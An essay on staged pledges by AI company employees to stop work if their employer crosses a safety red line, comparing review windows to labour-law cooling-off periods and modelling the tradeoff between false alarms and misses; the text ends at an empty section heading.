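# Staged escalation and review periods in AI employee pledges

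## What a staged pledge is

A staged pledge is a promise by a group of employees to take a costly joint action, such as a work stoppage or a joint resignation, if their employer crosses a stated line, but only after a fixed series of smaller steps. The idea comes from a debate among staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some of them think the work is dangerous and doubt that they can change its course alone, so they have looked for ways to commit in advance to acting together. In the simplest version, employees take the joint action as soon as the line is crossed, whereas in a staged version they first warn the company, demand an explanation and give themselves a set time to establish the facts.

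A signatory is an employee who has made the pledge and not withdrawn it. The red line is the act by the company that signatories want to prevent or respond to, and the trigger is the rule that determines when the next step of the pledge begins. Full action is the last and most drastic step. A false alarm occurs when signatories take full action although the company has not crossed the red line, and a miss occurs when the company has crossed it but they do not take full action.

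### The activation threshold

A researcher who objects to a decision can refuse the work or resign, but will usually lose income and career prospects by doing so. The effect on the company depends on how many others do the same. One departure rarely forces a company to change a training plan, while a hundred on the same day might. A researcher can therefore be willing to act as one of a hundred but not to go first, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts.

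A conditional pledge deals with this by setting an activation threshold, which is the number of signatories needed before the joint action binds anyone. If the threshold is 100, no signatory owes anything until the hundredth person signs. If only 90 people sign, all 90 keep working and none of them has broken a promise. If 100 sign, each knows that at least 99 colleagues have made the same commitment. Some crowdfunding sites use the same rule, charging backers only once a project has reached its goal. Choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff, since a low one can bind a group too small to matter and a high one may never be reached.

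The threshold protects signatories from having to act alone, but not from the risk of signing, because an employer who learns their names can retaliate against them long before the threshold is met. OpenAI staff have had recent reason to think about retaliation, though the facts are disputed. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

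### A pledge that counts heads

The most detailed public proposal for such a pledge, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, appeared on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026. Each signatory would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory sign the same statement. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could walk away by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work but refusing everything except safety projects. Part of the inspiration was the moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists voluntarily halted research they had pioneered, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

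The author would first survey laboratory staff to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what holds them back. Signatories would then use a secure website to give their real names and prove where they work. The operators would keep the names confidential unless the condition was met. Meanwhile, the site would show the number of signatories at each laboratory, identifying the laboratories only by letter. Signatories could revoke their pledge, and would have to do so if they left the laboratory for which they had signed.

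Some practical problems remain unsolved. The author knows of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address, and expects many researchers to fear for their jobs. Staff in the United States on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond employment.

In this proposal, the last required signature triggers the stoppage, regardless of what any company does or fails to do. The activation threshold and the trigger are therefore the same event. A review would have little to examine except whether the signatures are genuine, and the author did not include one. The rule is also demanding because every laboratory must reach N signatures. If six laboratories have thousands of signatories but the seventh is one short of N, the stoppage does not begin.

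The scheme still gives some advance notice. Anyone who knows N can compare it with the lowest public tally and see how close the stoppage is. The author intended this to help signatories plan in time, but companies, journalists and officials would see the same figures. The letters hide which laboratory is which, but not how close the tally is to the trigger. This warning has two weaknesses. Its length depends on chance, and could be months if signatures arrive slowly or an afternoon if the last twenty arrive together. The companies also have no specific charge to answer, since nobody has accused them of anything in particular.

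### One step or several

A pledge about a company's conduct, unlike one based on a headcount, requires somebody to decide whether the company has crossed the red line. Employees who see only part of the company's business can get this wrong.

The following example is invented and will recur. An AI company has promised to have an outside evaluation done before any large training run. A group of 150 researchers there pledge to stop capability work, meaning work that makes the models more powerful, for one month if the company starts a large run without that evaluation. Signatories can withdraw before the stoppage is due, and if fewer than 100 remain, nobody has to stop. One morning a signatory notices a very large job on the company's computing cluster but hasn't heard of any evaluation.

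With a one-step trigger, the signatories stop work as soon as they believe the line has been crossed. With a staged trigger, they first warn the company, telling it what they suspect and that the pledge is now in effect. They then demand an explanation, asking questions specific enough that the answers can be checked, such as who carried out the evaluation, on what date, and who outside the company can confirm it. The signatories test the answers during the review window, the fixed period between the suspected crossing and full action. If the suspicion holds up and at least 100 signatories remain, they stop work.

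Unions routinely authorise a strike before deciding whether to call one. Harvard University's page on its negotiations with one union, *Harvard Academic Workers Union (HAW-UAW)*, describes a typical example. The union opened a strike authorisation vote on 27 March 2026. If two-thirds of voters approved, its bargaining team could call a strike at any time but would not have to. Signatories to a staged pledge, by contrast, agree in advance what will move them from one step to the next. Labour law also requires notice or cooling-off periods for some strikes.

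How well the two designs work in the invented case depends on what the company has actually done and what happens while the signatories wait.

| Situation | One-step trigger | Staged trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator had examined the system, but under a confidentiality agreement | 150 researchers stop work for a month: a false alarm | The company produces the evaluator's confirmation and work continues |
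| No evaluation; the run goes on long after the window closes | The stoppage starts at once | The stoppage starts later, on firmer evidence |
| No evaluation; the run finishes inside the window | The stoppage starts while the run is under way | The stoppage starts when the model already exists |
| No evaluation; 51 signatories withdraw during the window | The stoppage starts before they can waver | 99 remain, so nobody has to stop: a miss |

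Staging would have helped in the case of the confidential evaluation, where a few days of questions would have prevented the false alarm. Signatories who act on a false alarm lose a month of work and perhaps their jobs. Colleagues who stopped in good faith will also hesitate the next time, and management can cite the mistake whenever the group raises another concern.

Staging also creates two dangers. The first is a divided group. Managers can use the window to answer honestly, but they can also use it to reassure some signatories and frighten others, and they do not need to win over all 150. In the invented case, 51 withdrawals, about a third of the group, are enough. The second danger is a fait accompli, an act that the company finishes before the signatories can respond. A stoppage after a training run ends may still punish the company or obstruct its next project, but it cannot undo the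 run. Whether fewer false alarms justify these risks depends largely on how much harm delay would do, which varies with the red line.

The early steps may put pressure on a company by themselves. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies fear their own staff coming to see them as the bad guys, because they would then find it harder to keep and recruit the people they need. If he is right, a formal warning from 150 researchers would hurt a company before anyone stopped work. However, Wiblin is arguing for more pressure of this kind, and a company has less reason to take a warning seriously if it doesn't expect full action to follow.

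### Organising at AI companies in late 2026

The largest joint statement by AI staff so far involved no pledge. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not promise to act themselves if the government ignored them.

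The letter gives a rough idea of how many people will put their names to a concern. On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask counted 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind, or 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent of the staff numbers on LinkedIn. His count is reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi. These figures probably far overstate how many would join a pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so signing carried little risk for most of their staff. Even if every signer had been ready to stop work on the terms of the May proposal, an N of 200 would have failed at Google by one name. It would apparently have failed at xAI too, since according to thezvi the one conspicuous absence from the letter was SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

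In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, staff at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to discuss how to organise, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Some urged their executives to pause development. In the same week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as a small unofficial project. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. This aim is very close to that of a conditional pledge, but the aims the Coalition has shared through the press include no trigger, activation threshold or specific joint action.

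Writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, Scott Alexander went further and called on safety-minded staff to form unions or union-like groups. He reports that the Coalition is already supporting interested employees and looking into other models. He thinks skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate as soon as a dozen of the best threatened to walk out. If he is right, an activation threshold of 100 would be higher than necessary, provided the right dozen signed. He gives no example of an AI company yielding to such a threat.

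Two suggestions in Astral Codex Ten come close to a pledge. In the first, organised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would each agree to strike if their own company built a certain type of model that is harder to monitor, so that neither company need fear the other racing ahead. This conditional promise between two groups has only one step. In the second, an employee body would threaten to investigate or "raise a fuss" if the company broke a promise. An investigation followed by a protest would begin a staged response, but Astral Codex Ten gives it no deadline or final action. Astral Codex Ten also calls for staff to hold companies to the commitments the companies made in September, for example by demanding independent evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date.

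Older campaigns in the technology industry offer a little evidence that pressure short of a stoppage can work. Kate Andrias recalls in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that in 2018 Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. They circulated an open letter, put pointed questions to management at company meetings and set up an online group, and Google eventually announced that it would not renew the contract. UK staff at Google DeepMind decided to unionise in May 2026. But Andrias acknowledges that organising in the technology industry has not scaled. Only 1.3 per cent of the US professional and technical services sector is unionised.

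Much of the public argument in late 2026 was instead about whether worried employees should leave. In "Against SURA", Alexander opposed the view that they are obliged to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their colleagues and competitors do. In "Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused", thezvi replied that people who quit major laboratories while raising the alarm obviously achieve something. Both were arguing about employees leaving whether or not others do, which an activation threshold is meant to avoid.

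No group of AI employees appears to have published a pledge with a staged trigger. One may exist in private, since much of the organising takes place in closed chats. For now, anyone drafting such a pledge has no example from an AI company to copy and must look elsewhere for experience with waiting periods, above all in labour law.

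## What labour law's cooling-off periods require and what they achieved

Labour law has the longest record of making workers wait before they stop work. In the United States, Britain and Canada, a union that wants to strike usually has to give notice, hold a vote or go through mediation first, and the US government can suspend some strikes that have already begun. Lawmakers had to decide much the same things as someone writing a staged pledge: what starts the waiting period, how long it lasts, who looks into the dispute and what happens when the period ends.

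### Notice periods in the United States and Britain

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private employers in the United States. Section 8(d), which Congress added in 1947, requires a union that wants to end or change its agreement with an employer to give written notice 60 days before the agreement expires and to inform federal mediators within 30 days of that notice. Until the 60 days have passed and the agreement has expired, the union may not strike and the employer may not lock out its workers. LeRoy and Johnson, in *Death by Lethal Injunction*, a critical history of US strike injunctions, class this as a cooling-off period. The mediators can offer help, but nobody investigates the dispute or decides who is right.

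In health care, the 60 days become 90, and section 8(g) also requires the union to give the hospital and the mediators at least 10 days' notice of the date and time of any strike or picket. The 10 days are mainly for the patients, since the hospital can use them to move people, postpone operations and arrange cover. It can also hire temporary nurses, which weakens the strike. A notice period that protects third parties nearly always helps the employer prepare as well.

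It is hard to say what either rule has achieved, because every renewal under the Act is subject to the same 60-day wait, which leaves no similar disputes without the wait for comparison.

In Britain, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires a union to give the employer a week's notice before it opens a strike ballot, win a majority, and then give notice again before the strike. No official examines the dispute at any stage. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cut the second notice from 14 days to 10 with effect from February 2026. It also extended the period in which a union can strike after a successful ballot from six months to twelve. The rule that at least half of those entitled to vote must do so will end under the Act on a date ministers choose. These changes are too recent for their effects to be known.

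### The 80-day injunction

The Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 law that introduced the 60-day notice, also lets the president seek to have a strike or lockout suspended. If he concludes that a strike or lockout affecting all or much of an industry would "imperil the national health or safety", he can appoint a board of inquiry. After the board reports, he can have the Attorney General ask a federal court for an injunction ordering strikers back to work or reopening a workplace the employer has closed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The UAW-Automakers Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023), the injunction starts an 80-day period in which both sides must "make every effort to adjust and settle their differences" with the help of federal mediators.

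If the parties have not settled after 60 of the 80 days, the board reports each side's position and the employer's last offer, and the president must publish the report, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. Over the next 15 days the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs workplace elections, holds a secret ballot of the employees on that offer. It then has five days to certify the result, after which the Attorney General must ask the court to lift the injunction. The dispute is over if the employees accepted the offer, but they may strike if they rejected it. The president reports to Congress, which can pass a law to settle the matter but has never done so in these cases.

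A board of inquiry may not make recommendations, and it often had almost no time to find facts. On 15 April 1967, President Johnson appointed one for a dispute at Avco, which made engines for military helicopters, and gave it a day to report. The board held a hearing in the town where the plant was located and reported on time, and the government obtained a temporary court order two days later. LeRoy and Johnson found this haste in many cases. Unions complained that they could not question the government's witnesses, and judges mostly accepted the board's account as given. The courts granted about 80 per cent of the government's requests.

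The facts that courts accepted have not always held up. In the 1959 steel strike, the district court expected some three million workers to be idle by the end of December if the strike continued. A 1961 study for the Labor Department, led by a Harvard professor, concluded that people usually seriously exaggerated the economic harm of steel strikes, partly because steelmakers produce more before a strike and catch up after it. The 80-day cooling-off period did nothing to correct such errors, since the board's second report covers only the parties' positions, their efforts to settle and the last offer.

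Presidents have used the Taft-Hartley procedure 37 times. The parties worked out their differences in about half of those cases, according to Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*, which cites the Congressional Research Service. A list in LeRoy and Johnson, based on a Labor Department report, shows that 16 of the first 20 disputes, from 1948 to 1962, led to an injunction. Eight of the 16 were settled while the injunction was in force and six after it ended. The other two involved several unions, some of which settled during the injunction and some afterwards. Strikes followed in at least four of the eight disputes that were not fully settled when the injunction ended.

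Half of the national emergency disputes were settled within 80 days, but many of these might have ended that soon without an injunction. The average large private-sector strike in the United States lasted 45 days from 1970 to 1989, according to *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999). The comparison is rough because national emergency disputes were probably harder to settle than the average, but nobody can say how many of the eight settlements the injunction produced. It contributed little to the settlement of the 1949–50 coal dispute, in which the miners stayed out despite the injunction and both sides bargained under the pressure of a strike.

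The last-offer ballots have a poorer record. A 1951 *Harvard Law Review* comment, quoted by LeRoy and Johnson, found that the votes had gone overwhelmingly against acceptance and that the West Coast longshoremen had refused to take part. House Democrats had objected in 1947 that such a ballot assumes the employees are always the stubborn side. The result is unsurprising because an employee risks little by voting no while the strike is suspended, and a large no vote strengthens the union's negotiators when bargaining resumes.

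The most recent case is the most favourable to the procedure. In autumn 2002 the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators, locked out longshore workers at 29 West Coast ports. The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023) records that President George W. Bush appointed a board of inquiry, citing foreign trade and military supplies. The government obtained an injunction, the ports reopened, and the two sides reached a tentative agreement in November, well within the 80 days. But the injunction ended a stoppage that the employers had begun, so it relieved the workers of pressure at least as much as it restrained them.

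A fixed period also suits some work badly. In a maritime dispute that reached the federal appeals court in 1962, employers pointed out that many Pacific voyages take longer than the 80-day injunction. Shippers were reluctant to send cargo on vessels whose crews might be free to strike mid-voyage. The seamen wanted contracts allowing them to stop work when the 80 days were up. The trial judge forbade such contracts, in effect extending the injunction by months. The appeals court overruled him because Congress had set the limit at 80 days. An AI training run raises the same difficulty, since it will not necessarily end when a review period does.

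LeRoy and Johnson argue that the injunctions did lasting harm to several strong unions, above all in steel and shipping. In their account, most of these unions lost their strikes and lost ground in bargaining, and the president, by intervening, cast them as a threat to the nation. The evidence is weaker for their wider claim that a few dozen interventions helped cause the long decline in American strikes. They rely partly on the fall in large strikes in 1978, the year of President Carter's coal injunction, but many other things were affecting American unions at the time.

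### Railways and the dispute of 2022

The Railway Labor Act of 1926, which also covers airlines, requires waiting at several stages. A railway or union that wants to change an agreement must give 30 days' notice. If talks fail, a federal agency called the National Mediation Board mediates for as long as it sees fit. Once the agency gives up and either side refuses arbitration, a 30-day cooling-off period begins. The process can end there, but Welborn (2002), in *The Railway Labor Act*, describes a further stage for disputes that the agency finds could deprive part of the country of essential transport. The president can appoint an emergency board, which normally has 30 days to investigate and report, and the parties must then wait another 30 days. Emergency boards customarily recommend terms, which Taft-Hartley boards are not allowed to do.

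The national freight dispute of 2022 went through every stage. Twelve unions representing about 115,000 workers had been in talks with the railways for more than two years when the mediators released them in June. President Biden's emergency board began work on 18 July and reported on 16 August, recommending pay rises of 24 per cent over five years, backdated to 2020. It largely left the unions' complaints about attendance rules and sick leave to further bargaining. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 15 September, the day before a strike would have become lawful, after about 20 hours of talks with the Labor Secretary.

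Members of eight unions ratified that agreement, but members of the other four rejected it, and the parties extended the cooling-off period into December while they kept negotiating. Congress then passed a law imposing the agreement on all twelve unions, which Biden signed on 2 December, a week before the new deadline. The Senate had rejected a proposal to add seven days of paid sick leave, which many of those who voted no wanted most.

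The investigation was useful, because its pay recommendation became the basis of the agreement, and eight unions accepted the result. But the dispute also illustrates a problem that the Labor Department's steel study had described in 1961, which is that if the government offers another route to a settlement, the parties will almost inevitably take it instead of settling themselves. Congress had imposed rail settlements before, and a railway that expected it to do so again after the final deadline had less reason to give way on sick leave, because the threatened strike would probably never take place.

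Taft-Hartley has no comparable last step, which some in Washington considered a fault. The Congressional Research Service summarised a bill that would have moved railways and airlines into the 80-day system. The bill would also have given the government three further options for transport disputes still unresolved at the end, on the premise that the 80 days might well achieve nothing.

### Strike votes and conciliation in Canada

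Canada provides better evidence than the United States because its provinces make most of their own labour law and have chosen different rules. Many have required conciliation, in which a government officer tries to help the parties settle after their contract has expired. Some added a second stage, a board with a neutral chair and a member from each side, and published its recommendations to pressure the parties. Cooling-off periods after conciliation, where required, lasted between 2 and 21 days. By 1993, eight of the ten provinces also required a majority of union members to approve a strike in a vote.

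| Rule | What opens the period | How long | Who examines the dispute | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private employers, section 8(d) | Notice to end or change an agreement | 60 days (90 in health care), or until the agreement expires if later | Nobody, though mediators can help | The union may strike |
| US health care, section 8(g) | Notice of a strike or picket | 10 days | Nobody | The strike may begin at the stated time |
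| Taft-Hartley emergencies | A court injunction | Up to 80 days | A board of inquiry, which may not recommend terms | After a ballot on the last offer, the injunction ends and a strike is lawful |
| US railways and airlines | Notice of a change, then release from mediation | 30 days' notice, open-ended mediation, 30 days, and usually 60 more if there is an emergency board | The emergency board, which usually recommends terms | The union may strike unless Congress intervenes |
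| Britain since February 2026 | Notice of a ballot, then notice of action | 7 days before the ballot and 10 before the action | Nobody | The union may strike while the ballot is valid, for up to 12 months |
| Canadian provinces, 1967–1993 | The end of conciliation | 2 to 21 days, where there was a period | A conciliation officer, sometimes followed by a board | The union may strike, in most provinces only after a majority vote |

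Cramton and colleagues used these differences to estimate each rule's effect, allowing for industry, year, region, workforce size and the history of the previous contract. They examined 4,340 private-sector negotiations between January 1967 and March 1993, each covering at least 500 workers. About 16 per cent led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days.

| Rule | Estimated change in the chance of a strike | Standard error |
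|---|---|---|
| Conciliation officer | −1.5 percentage points | 5.6 |
| Conciliation officer and board | −3.7 | 5.3 |
| Cooling-off period, per 10 days | −0.8 | 4.3 |
| Mandatory strike vote | −7.5 | 3.0 |
| Employer's option to call a vote on its offer | +4.0 | 2.7 |

On these estimates, a province with both stages of conciliation and a two-week cooling-off period would have a strike rate about 5 percentage points lower than a province with neither, but the estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero. In a larger sample of 12,929 strikes of all sizes, cooling-off periods had an estimated effect of zero on how long strikes lasted. Conciliation was, if anything, associated with longer strikes, perhaps because it prevented strikes over disputes that were easier to settle and left the harder ones.

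Cramton and colleagues conclude that compulsory conciliation and cooling-off periods were largely ineffective at reducing strikes. This is slightly too strong, because their estimates rule out a very large benefit from waiting but not a moderate one. With a standard error of 4.3 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a ten-day cooling-off period runs from about 9 points fewer strikes to about 8 points more, and either would be a large change from the average of 16 per cent.

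Earlier Canadian studies by Gunderson, Kervin and Reid, published in 1986 and 1989, found that conciliation significantly reduced strikes. Cramton and colleagues reproduced that result using the same years, 1971 to 1985, but when they extended the data to 1967–1993, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The earlier result may therefore have been due to conditions in that period rather than to the conciliation rule.

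The strike vote has the strongest result in the table. Its estimated effect is almost half the average strike rate, and even the smallest reduction in the range is more than one point. Strikes were also shorter where votes were mandatory, by 7 days according to Gunderson and Melino (1990) and by 16 according to Cramton and colleagues. The economists had expected little from this rule because many unions' own constitutions already required a vote. They took the result as a sign that some unions had been calling strikes that most members did not support. However, only three provinces introduced the rule during the period, so the estimate depends partly on comparing places that differed in other ways. The researchers also had to assume, without a formal test, that provinces did not pass these laws because of their strike records.

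Letting employers call the vote seems to have worked less well. Some provinces let an employer put its latest offer directly to the members once in each negotiation, and strikes were somewhat more common there. The effect was not statistically significant in the long sample, although Gunderson and his co-authors had found a large one in the shorter period. One explanation is that union leaders who fear losing such a vote stir up their members beforehand and hold back concessions that would make a deal look close. The Taft-Hartley ballots on the employer's last offer also went badly.

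Waiting also appears to have cost workers money. Cramton and colleagues estimate that each ten days of cooling-off reduced the final wage settlement by about 4 per cent after inflation, although lawmakers had meant the rule to be neutral. A reduction is plausible because a union can work to rule or drag its feet during the wait but cannot strike, which weakens its bargaining position. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because the same study found that a 100-day strike lowered wages by about 8 per cent. Ten days of enforced waiting would then be as damaging as roughly 50 days on strike. The study is therefore better evidence that delay favours employers than of how much it lowers wages.

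Rules that changed the parties' bargaining power had some of the largest effects. A ban on replacing strikers was associated with wages about 4 per cent higher and, in the sample of all strikes, with stoppages about 50 per cent longer. These results are also disputed, because John Budd's 1996 study of manufacturing found no such effects between 1965 and 1985.

### Cooler tempers or a later deadline

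Defenders of cooling-off periods argue that they let anger fade, give negotiators time to find a compromise, and allow facts to emerge that neither side had considered. The 2002 port dispute fits this account, as do the eight disputes between 1948 and 1962 that ended during the injunction. The Canadian estimates for conciliation and cooling-off also support it, but only weakly.

Critics reply that people bargain seriously when a deadline is close, and that a compulsory delay gives them a later one. The 2022 rail agreement came the day before a strike would have been lawful. The 1951 *Harvard Law Review* comment observed that when the president appointed a board before a strike date, the parties often stopped negotiating until the injunction arrived. It concluded that the procedure had sometimes delayed strikes but seldom prevented them. The Labor Department's steel study rejected as mostly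 fallacious the belief that workers calm down during an enforced wait, since they are as likely to grow angrier.

Economic theory helps explain why waiting alone may do so little. In the bargaining model that Cramton and colleagues use, disputes last because the employer knows how much it can afford and the union does not. Every employer has a reason to say it can afford little, so the union does not believe the claim. Enduring a costly strike makes the claim more credible, because a richer employer would have settled. Holding out costs less during a cooling-off period, so the union learns less from each day of it than from a day on strike. In this model, the union learns what the employer can afford only if delay costs somebody money or somebody investigates.

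The evidence favours the critics when a rule imposes only a delay. The rules that achieved more also gave the parties something to do. Most Canadian provinces required union members to vote, and in the rail dispute an outside board worked out a pay figure. The Taft-Hartley timetable also included a vote, but on a question that let employees show defiance without giving anything up, whereas members in a Canadian strike vote had to say whether they were willing to stop work themselves.

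### How far the comparison holds

Governments impose all these cooling-off periods on people who may not want them, whereas signatories would write a review window into their own pledge. This difference makes the disappointing Canadian results less discouraging for pledges. Cramton and colleagues suggest that compulsory procedures failed because unions and employers already used such procedures voluntarily wherever they helped, so the law added only cases where they did not help. If so, the studies measure the effects of forced waiting and provide little evidence about a group that chooses to wait because it has questions to ask.

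A voluntary review window in a pledge is also weaker because it restrains only the signatories, unless the company agrees to a standstill. A Taft-Hartley injunction binds both sides, and an employer that ignores it is in contempt of court. US labour law also generally requires employers to keep existing conditions in place while bargaining continues.

The subject of the dispute differs too. A union and an employer can compromise on pay, but there is no halfway point between having had an outside evaluation done and not having had one. The comparison still favours the pledge, because it is easier to prove that an evaluation took place than that an employer cannot afford a rise. In the invented case, the evaluator's confirmation could settle the matter in days and would be hard to fake, whereas a strike over pay reveals what an employer can afford only through weeks of losses. This advantage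 shrinks if the company has honest reasons for secrecy, because its silence then looks the same as a guilty company's.

The harm from delay is also much easier to repair in a dispute over pay. The rail workers waited more than two years and received rises backdated to 2020. Steelmakers can make up lost output, and an economic study that LeRoy and Johnson cite found that strikes had no measurable effect on production in 38 of 63 US manufacturing industries. But if a training run finishes while a pledge's signatories are waiting, their stoppage can no longer affect it. The stockpiling of steel before a strike is also a warning for pledges, because employers who knew when a strike might start have used the time to make themselves less vulnerable to it.

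A union that is free to strike after a cooling-off period can still decide not to, whereas signatories of a pledge have promised to act at the deadline. The labour record contains no stoppage that began automatically at a deadline, so it does not show how many signatories would keep such a promise. It does give reason to expect a company to bargain according to what it thinks will happen after the deadline, as the railways could in 2022.

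The strike vote is the rule most worth borrowing, though the finding on it needs careful interpretation. Signatories would learn from a vote shortly before full action whether their colleagues are still willing, and in the invented case the requirement that at least 100 remain serves a similar purpose. But the Canadian economists counted every strike that did not happen as a cost saved, and had no reason to ask whether a particular strike would have been justified. That is the main question for a pledge, because a vote could prevent a justified stoppage as well as a false alarm. Even a large fall in the number of stoppages would therefore not show that the rule had improved the pledge.

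## Deciding whether a review is worth the delay

A review window protects against false alarms, but whether that is worth its risks depends on how reliable the review is, how much harm a false alarm does and how much of the benefit of acting is lost while signatories wait. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities at an AI company. The figures below are invented and are useful mainly for showing which estimates matter most when drafting a pledge.

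### False alarms and misses

Suppose employees across the industry notice 1,000 suspicious events, such as unexplained jobs on a computing cluster, and 100 of them are real crossings of a red line. The employees first check each event against what they can see for themselves. They correctly flag 90 per cent of the real crossings and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the other events, which gives 270 flags, 90 correct and 180 wrong. Most flags are wrong even though the check is fairly good, because innocent events are nine times as common as crossings.

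The employees could take full action on every flag, or they could review each flagged event with a second, equally accurate check. The two checks are independent, meaning that an innocent event that fooled the first is no more likely than any other innocent event to fool the second.

| Procedure | Justified actions | False alarms | Misses | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
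| First check only | 90 | 180 | 10 | 33% |
| First check and one review | 81 | 36 | 19 | 69% |
| First check and two reviews | 73 | 7 | 27 | 91% |

One review prevents 144 false alarms and adds nine misses, or 16 false alarms prevented for each extra miss. It is worth having unless a miss is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Another review would be less worthwhile, preventing fewer than four false alarms for each extra miss. These counts don't include the effect of delay on the 81 justified actions, which all come later than they would without a review, some perhaps too late to do much good.

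### The price of waiting

Let p be the chance that a flagged crossing is real, B the benefit of acting at once on a real crossing, and F the harm from a false alarm. The review confirms a share s of the real crossings and wrongly confirms a share f of the false alarms. To account for the delay, let d be the share of B left when the review window closes. If signatories can then achieve only half of what they could have achieved on the first day, d is 0.5.

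Signatories who act at once gain B if the crossing is real and lose F if it is not. On average, acting at once is worth:

pB − (1 − p)F

Signatories who wait act only if the review confirms the suspicion, and by then a response to a real crossing is worth dB. On average, waiting is worth:

psdB − (1 − p)fF

Waiting is better when its value is higher. Collecting the F terms on one side and the B terms on the other gives the condition:

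(1 − p)(1 − f)F > p(1 − sd)B

The left side is the expected saving from the false alarms the review prevents. The right side is the expected loss from real crossings that the review wrongly clears and from responding late to those it confirms.

In the invented figures, p is 1/3, s is 0.9 and f is 0.2. If delay doesn't reduce the benefit, waiting is better once F is above 0.06B, which is the same 16-to-one ratio as before. F must be above 0.34B if delay halves the benefit, and above 0.63B if delay eliminates it.

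The last result makes a review look useful even when nothing is left to save, because the condition compares waiting only with acting at once. Acting at once is itself a mistake when F is that high. When only a third of flags are real, signatories do better to ignore a flag than to act on it if F is above 0.5B.

Doctors face the same three options. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate them. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower probability, test only between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. When d is 1, the waiting condition is the same as the formula for the higher probability in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023). That formula has no equivalent of d because it assumes that treatment works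 as well after the test as before.

If signatories also have the option of doing nothing, a review can be the best choice only if sd is greater than f. With the invented figures, at least 22 per cent of the benefit must survive the wait. If less survives, signatories should either act at once or ignore the flag, depending on F. A review therefore makes little sense for a red line that the company can cross completely and irreversibly within the review window.

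Urgency also matters in medicine. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors said what they would do for hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. Their answers implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient without a test only if the probability of disease was above 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for an unstable patient. The test was the same, but an untreated infection would do more harm to the unstable patient. By the same reasoning, a pledge with several red lines could require a review for some and not for others.

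### What a false alarm costs

F includes the pay, jobs and visas that signatories risk when they stop work over a false alarm. Signatories with the most to lose will probably want the most certainty before they stop work. Signatories also risk many of the same losses when the alarm is real, so B has to be the benefit minus those losses.

Scott Alexander thinks the risk to jobs is smaller than it looks. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, he notes that employees who strike over a matter unrelated to working conditions lose their legal protection against being fired. But he argues that a company would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each, especially since that would probably make national news. If he is right, F is lower and a review is harder to justify. He also warns that AI systems could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year.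 A review of a few days would hardly matter on that timescale, but repeated extensions would.

F also includes the damage to the credibility of the next alarm, which is greatest for a pledge that can be used only once. Employees can in principle repeat a one-month stoppage, but a group that has resigned cannot resign again. With the invented figures, a group that resigns at the first flag has a two-in-three chance of wasting its only resignation, compared with 31 per cent if it waits for a review to confirm the flag.

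Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the company will later cross a red line for real and that the pledge would have answered it equally well. Using up the pledge on a false alarm then forfeits 0.25B on average, even if nobody loses a job. A justified resignation also uses up the pledge, so its net benefit is 0.75B. The loss from a false alarm is therefore at least a third of that net benefit, about five times the minimum at which waiting is worthwhile if delay does no harm.

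B is only the amount by which a stoppage reduces the danger, so it may be small even if the red line guards against a catastrophe. And if a false alarm spoils a later response to the same danger, F grows along with B. Believing that the red line guards against a catastrophe is therefore not enough to conclude that B is far larger than F and that signatories should act on the first flag.

At the other extreme, a review is pointless if signatories would stop work whatever it found. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes this point about medical testing, where a further test is useful only if the result could change the treatment. In the invented figures, about 6 per cent of the events that the review clears are still real crossings. If F is below 0.06B, signatories should stop work even when the review clears an event, so they gain nothing from the review.

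### When the company controls the evidence

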